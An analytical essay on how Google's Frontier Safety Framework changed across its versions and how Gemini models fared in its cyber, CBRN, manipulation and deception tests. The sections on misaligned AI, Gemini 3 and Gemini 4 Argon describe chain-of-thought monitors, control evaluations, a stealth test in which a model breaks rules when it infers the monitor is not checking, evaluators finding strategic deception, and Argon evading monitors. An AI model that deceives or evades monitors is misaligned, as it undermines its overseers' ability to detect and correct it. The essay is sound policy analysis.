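
### What became of the seven levels

Google widened the framework to more risks, as it had promised, and also dropped several of the original levels. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

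| Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy 1 | Removed | – |
| Bio amateur enablement 1 | CBRN uplift 1, which covers all four kinds of weapon | Kept with a new definition; 3.1 adds a tracked level below it |
| Bio expert enablement 1 | No equivalent | – |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Kept, with full automation as one example of a drastic cut in cost | Removed |
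| Cyber enablement 1 | Cyber uplift 1: makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | Kept, without the tenfold figure |
| Machine learning R&D 1 | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Kept, without a figure |
| Machine learning R&D 2 | Full automation of AI research at a competitive cost | Automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost |
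| – | Two levels for deceptive alignment | Illustrative in 3.0; one tracked level in 3.1 |
| – | – | Harmful manipulation 1 |

Google explained only one of the removals in version 2.0, that of Autonomy 1, the capability Mowshowitz had called a five-alarm fire. It wrote in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. Google's analysis, which it did not publish, suggested that no extra safeguards on release would be necessary to deal with people misusing a model with this capability.

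It gave no reason for dropping the level about experts. CBRN uplift 1 covered help for a "low-resourced actor", so a model that helped a well-funded virologist, and nobody else, design a new pathogen could have stayed below every biological threshold.

Version 2.0 had the most measurable definitions of the four versions, including a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks and a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Seven months later Google removed both numbers and defined the misuse levels by whether a model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

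Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is

0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 deaths a year.

Google's phrase doesn't specify whether severity is judged by the ten expected deaths or the 100,000 possible ones. The new definition is closer than a test score to what people care about, but it depends on estimates of how likely attacks are. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls such estimates "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data.

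The first machine learning level changed more subtly. In version 1.0, a model reached this level if it "could" significantly accelerate research. Version 2.0 changed the wording to "can or has been used" to do so, and version 3.0 to "has been used". Google can observe its own research, so the last wording is easier to check. But a model now reaches the level only after it has accelerated research, so Google has to rely on the alert threshold below that level for all advance warning.

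### When Google tests

Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals, and version 3.0 replaced them with a schedule tied to releases. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Version 3.1 exempts small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if Google's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

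This approach is easier to run than a rule based on effective compute, but it guarantees less during development. Google says it also runs parts of the process before release but does not say how often, so a large model could improve for months inside the company without a full assessment being required.

The safety buffer has become vaguer too. Version 1.0 gave a minimum for it, and the Gemini 2.5 report placed the alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, but the glossary of version 3.1 says Google sets them "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. Google still intends the alerts to go off before a model can reach a CCL between two assessments, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

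### Safeguards for each level

Version 2.0 supplied half of the missing mitigation plans by matching security levels to dangerous capabilities. Google recommended RAND's security level 2 for the CBRN capability level and both cyber capability levels, level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that fully automates it.

The security levels were lower than readers of version 1.0 would have expected. In that version, Google had equated even its first step above ordinary security with roughly RAND level 3. Unless RAND's scale changed between its interim and final reports, Google now called for less than that first step at three of the five misuse levels. It reasoned that low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal a model, and that cyber defences may improve along with cyber attacks.

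The weakness in the first argument is that the thief and the user may be different people. Version 3.1 partly addresses this with a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Possible measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a 24-hour incident response team. Frontier Risk considers the change especially valuable, as AI companies increasingly recognise the danger from insiders.

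All these levels remain recommendations. In version 2.0, Google wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 allows Google to accept weaker security than it recommends, for instance if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google could therefore cite a rival's poor security to justify its own.

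For released models, Google dropped the four deployment levels and applied the process from the second-highest level to every CCL. Staff build safeguards, write a safety case, and release the model only after an internal body has approved it. This is stricter than version 1.0, which would have let Google decide that the industry's usual filters were enough for some CCLs. However, the new process no longer includes a preset limit on the number of incidents.

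Version 2.0 kept the clause about putting a model on hold but softened it to something a response plan "may involve". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit the clause and instead list the conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable. For a model at a misuse CCL, good enough security is a condition of both further development and release, while good enough safeguards against misuse are a condition of release only. Under these conditions, Google ought to stop developing such a model if its security is not good enough, but it no longer states that it would.

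Version 3.0 fixed one serious gap in version 1.0, which had largely dealt with public release. Google extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the machine learning CCLs. Version 3.1 changed "large-scale" to "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building Google's security systems, so a small deployment can now require a review if the work is sensitive.

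### Misaligned AI

Version 2.0 included the work on misalignment that Google had promised. It addressed deceptive alignment, which Google defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control, and set two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without safeguards. As a safeguard, Google proposed an automatic monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. At the second level, a model can get past such monitoring. Google had no safeguard for this level and described developing one as future work.

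A developer first argues that a model cannot do serious damage. Once that is no longer true, the developer argues that the monitor would catch any attempt, and supports this with a "control evaluation", in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold against a model trying to defeat them. Once that argument fails too, the model has reached the second level.

This section added something new but committed Google to little. In version 3.0, Google described it as "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk, so a model could have reached either level without any consequence under the framework.

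In version 3.1 Google merged misalignment with machine learning R&D, turned the first level into a Tracked Capability Level with almost the same definition, and removed the second level. A model that reaches the tracked level now gets periodic risk assessments that cover internal use, and further safeguards if Google finds the risk unacceptable. These obligations are firmer, although Google now classes the level under significant harm instead of severe harm. Frontier Risk calls the tracked level arguably the most important one to get right, and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

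### Outsiders and internal decisions

Google thanked one outside organisation in version 1.0 and seven in version 2.0, including the UK AI Safety Institute, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR. It also thanked several independent researchers in version 2.0. Google wrote that it might bring in external evaluators, and that it aimed to tell governments if a model reached a CCL and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

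An alarm does not trigger that last promise, and neither does reaching a CCL if Google believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. Version 3.1 keeps the same condition and, as Frontier Risk points out, does not specify when outside experts would take part, what their role would be or what they would get to see.

Google made progress on accountability and then retreated. Version 2.0 named the bodies that could approve a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 has a one-paragraph section on governance that names nobody. Frontier Risk complains that it does not explain who can block a release or what happens if internal teams disagree.

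### The Gemini 2.5 alarm

The mechanism was first used publicly with Gemini 2.5. In its July 2025 technical report, Google said that no model in the family had reached a CCL, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber uplift 1. In response, Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

The alarm came from a test in which an AI agent attempted "capture the flag" challenges, the kind of hacking exercise Google had used on Gemini 1.0. Google and an outside company built 50 of them and rated 12 as hard, meaning suitable for an experienced professional. They chose the tasks by studying real attacks and identifying four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges.

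As Google later described the method, the agent can run commands and scripts and search the web. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge, and one success is enough. That is a generous standard. A model that succeeds only 1.5% of the time has about a 95% chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts:

1 − 0.985^200 ≈ 0.95.

With 10 attempts, its chance would be 14%. This scoring makes sense for a warning, because a criminal can try repeatedly too, but it overstates the danger when each failure might alert the victim.

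To connect the score to real harm, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It divided each into seven phases and asked one or two experts what each phase had cost and how much of the work AI might take over. The link between solving half the hard challenges and a dangerous fall in costs therefore depends on the judgement of a few people.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, triggered a second alert, this time for CBRN weapons (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025). At first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself, but later analysis persuaded the company that it had not.

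### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's documents

By then Google faced criticism over when it had disclosed its tests. In March 2025 it had released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a short summary of a model's limits and safety results. It published the first card in April. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

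Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians in an open letter in August, said this broke the Seoul pledges. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outsiders.

Google has the better case if the pledges are read literally. The companies had promised to assess their models before release and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but they had not promised a report on every model or set a date for one. Version 2.0 did not require such reports either.

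The critics were right about the purpose, though. Calling a model "experimental" or "preview" does not make it less useful to an attacker if anyone can sign up for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also crossed the cyber threshold, which is when openness matters most, yet people were using the model before they could read how Google had tested it.

### Gemini 3 and the moving alarm

Google published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, almost twice as many as its predecessors. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly.

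Google had expected the old set of challenges to become too easy, so it had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

This is the option that version 1.0 called "more precise early warning evaluations". It was a reasonable choice, because the new challenges are closer to real attacks. But a score of zero out of 13 shows little about how far a model is from succeeding, since it may have failed at the first stage or the last.

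Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alarm for CBRN weapons, although the earlier Deep Think had. It did significantly better than earlier models on one set of biology questions, including a notable gain over Deep Think on cloning tasks, and about the same on a set of virology questions. Google explains that version 3.0 of the framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Its other evidence supports the result. Experts who tried to extract help from the model found that it mostly saved time compared with using the internet and gave too little detail for an amateur to act on. Even so, a company that can redefine its threshold between two models can make an alarm stop without making anything safer. Google did keep its CBRN safeguards in place.

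Tests in the newer domains gave no cause for alarm. In a study of manipulation, 610 people in Britain either talked to a chatbot or read cards with arguments on a topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative techniques more often. In machine learning research, it scored well below the alert threshold on five engineering tasks that each take a person several hours.

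Google also tested for the ability to deceive, a category that version 1.0 did not include. In one stealth test, the model acts as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking rules if it works out when an automatic monitor is checking. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven tests of awareness of its own situation. Outside evaluators found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not stealthy enough to avoid detection.

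The external testing covered every domain and is the clearest advance on the vague promise of 2024. But Google did not name the testers in its account of their findings, and the claim that those findings are consistent with Google's own comes from Google itself.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model in the line, was even better at cyber tasks. It too passed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL, according to an excerpt from its model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents.

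Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. According to Google's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds. These are the CCL for cyber uplift, the CCL for CBRN uplift (because of biological information), and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

The wording is ambiguous. A model that passes an alert threshold is by definition approaching a CCL, and Google's models had been approaching the cyber CCL since Gemini 2.5. Google could have used a clearer category, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which requires it to add safeguards as if the model had reached that level. Mowshowitz takes the summary to mean that Argon may have crossed the thresholds, and Google's actions fit that reading, because it added new safeguards and limited the first release.

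That release went to a group of trusted cyber defenders, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports, while Google took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for early access to models. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes a statement that those defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon without its cyber guardrails. Treating users differently follows version 1.0's idea that safeguards have to suit the use, and it also depends on choosing the trusted users well.

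Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though models are automating parts of the work, with people still involved. The 217-page report came out in October, within weeks of the model's first limited release. Dragan and Popa introduced Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). This was a great improvement on the sparse documents of spring 2025.

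Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found many of the scores impossible to interpret, and pointed out that Google compared Argon with whichever older model made Argon look better. He also worried that overall judgements were increasingly replacing fixed tests. He argued that this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He thought the leading laboratories' decisions had been reasonable so far.

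He also writes in his summary of the report that Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but that when the model has a reason to, it can often evade the monitors that read it, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Google's framework had included a critical level for models that monitoring could no longer reliably catch, but Google removed it less than six months before announcing Argon.
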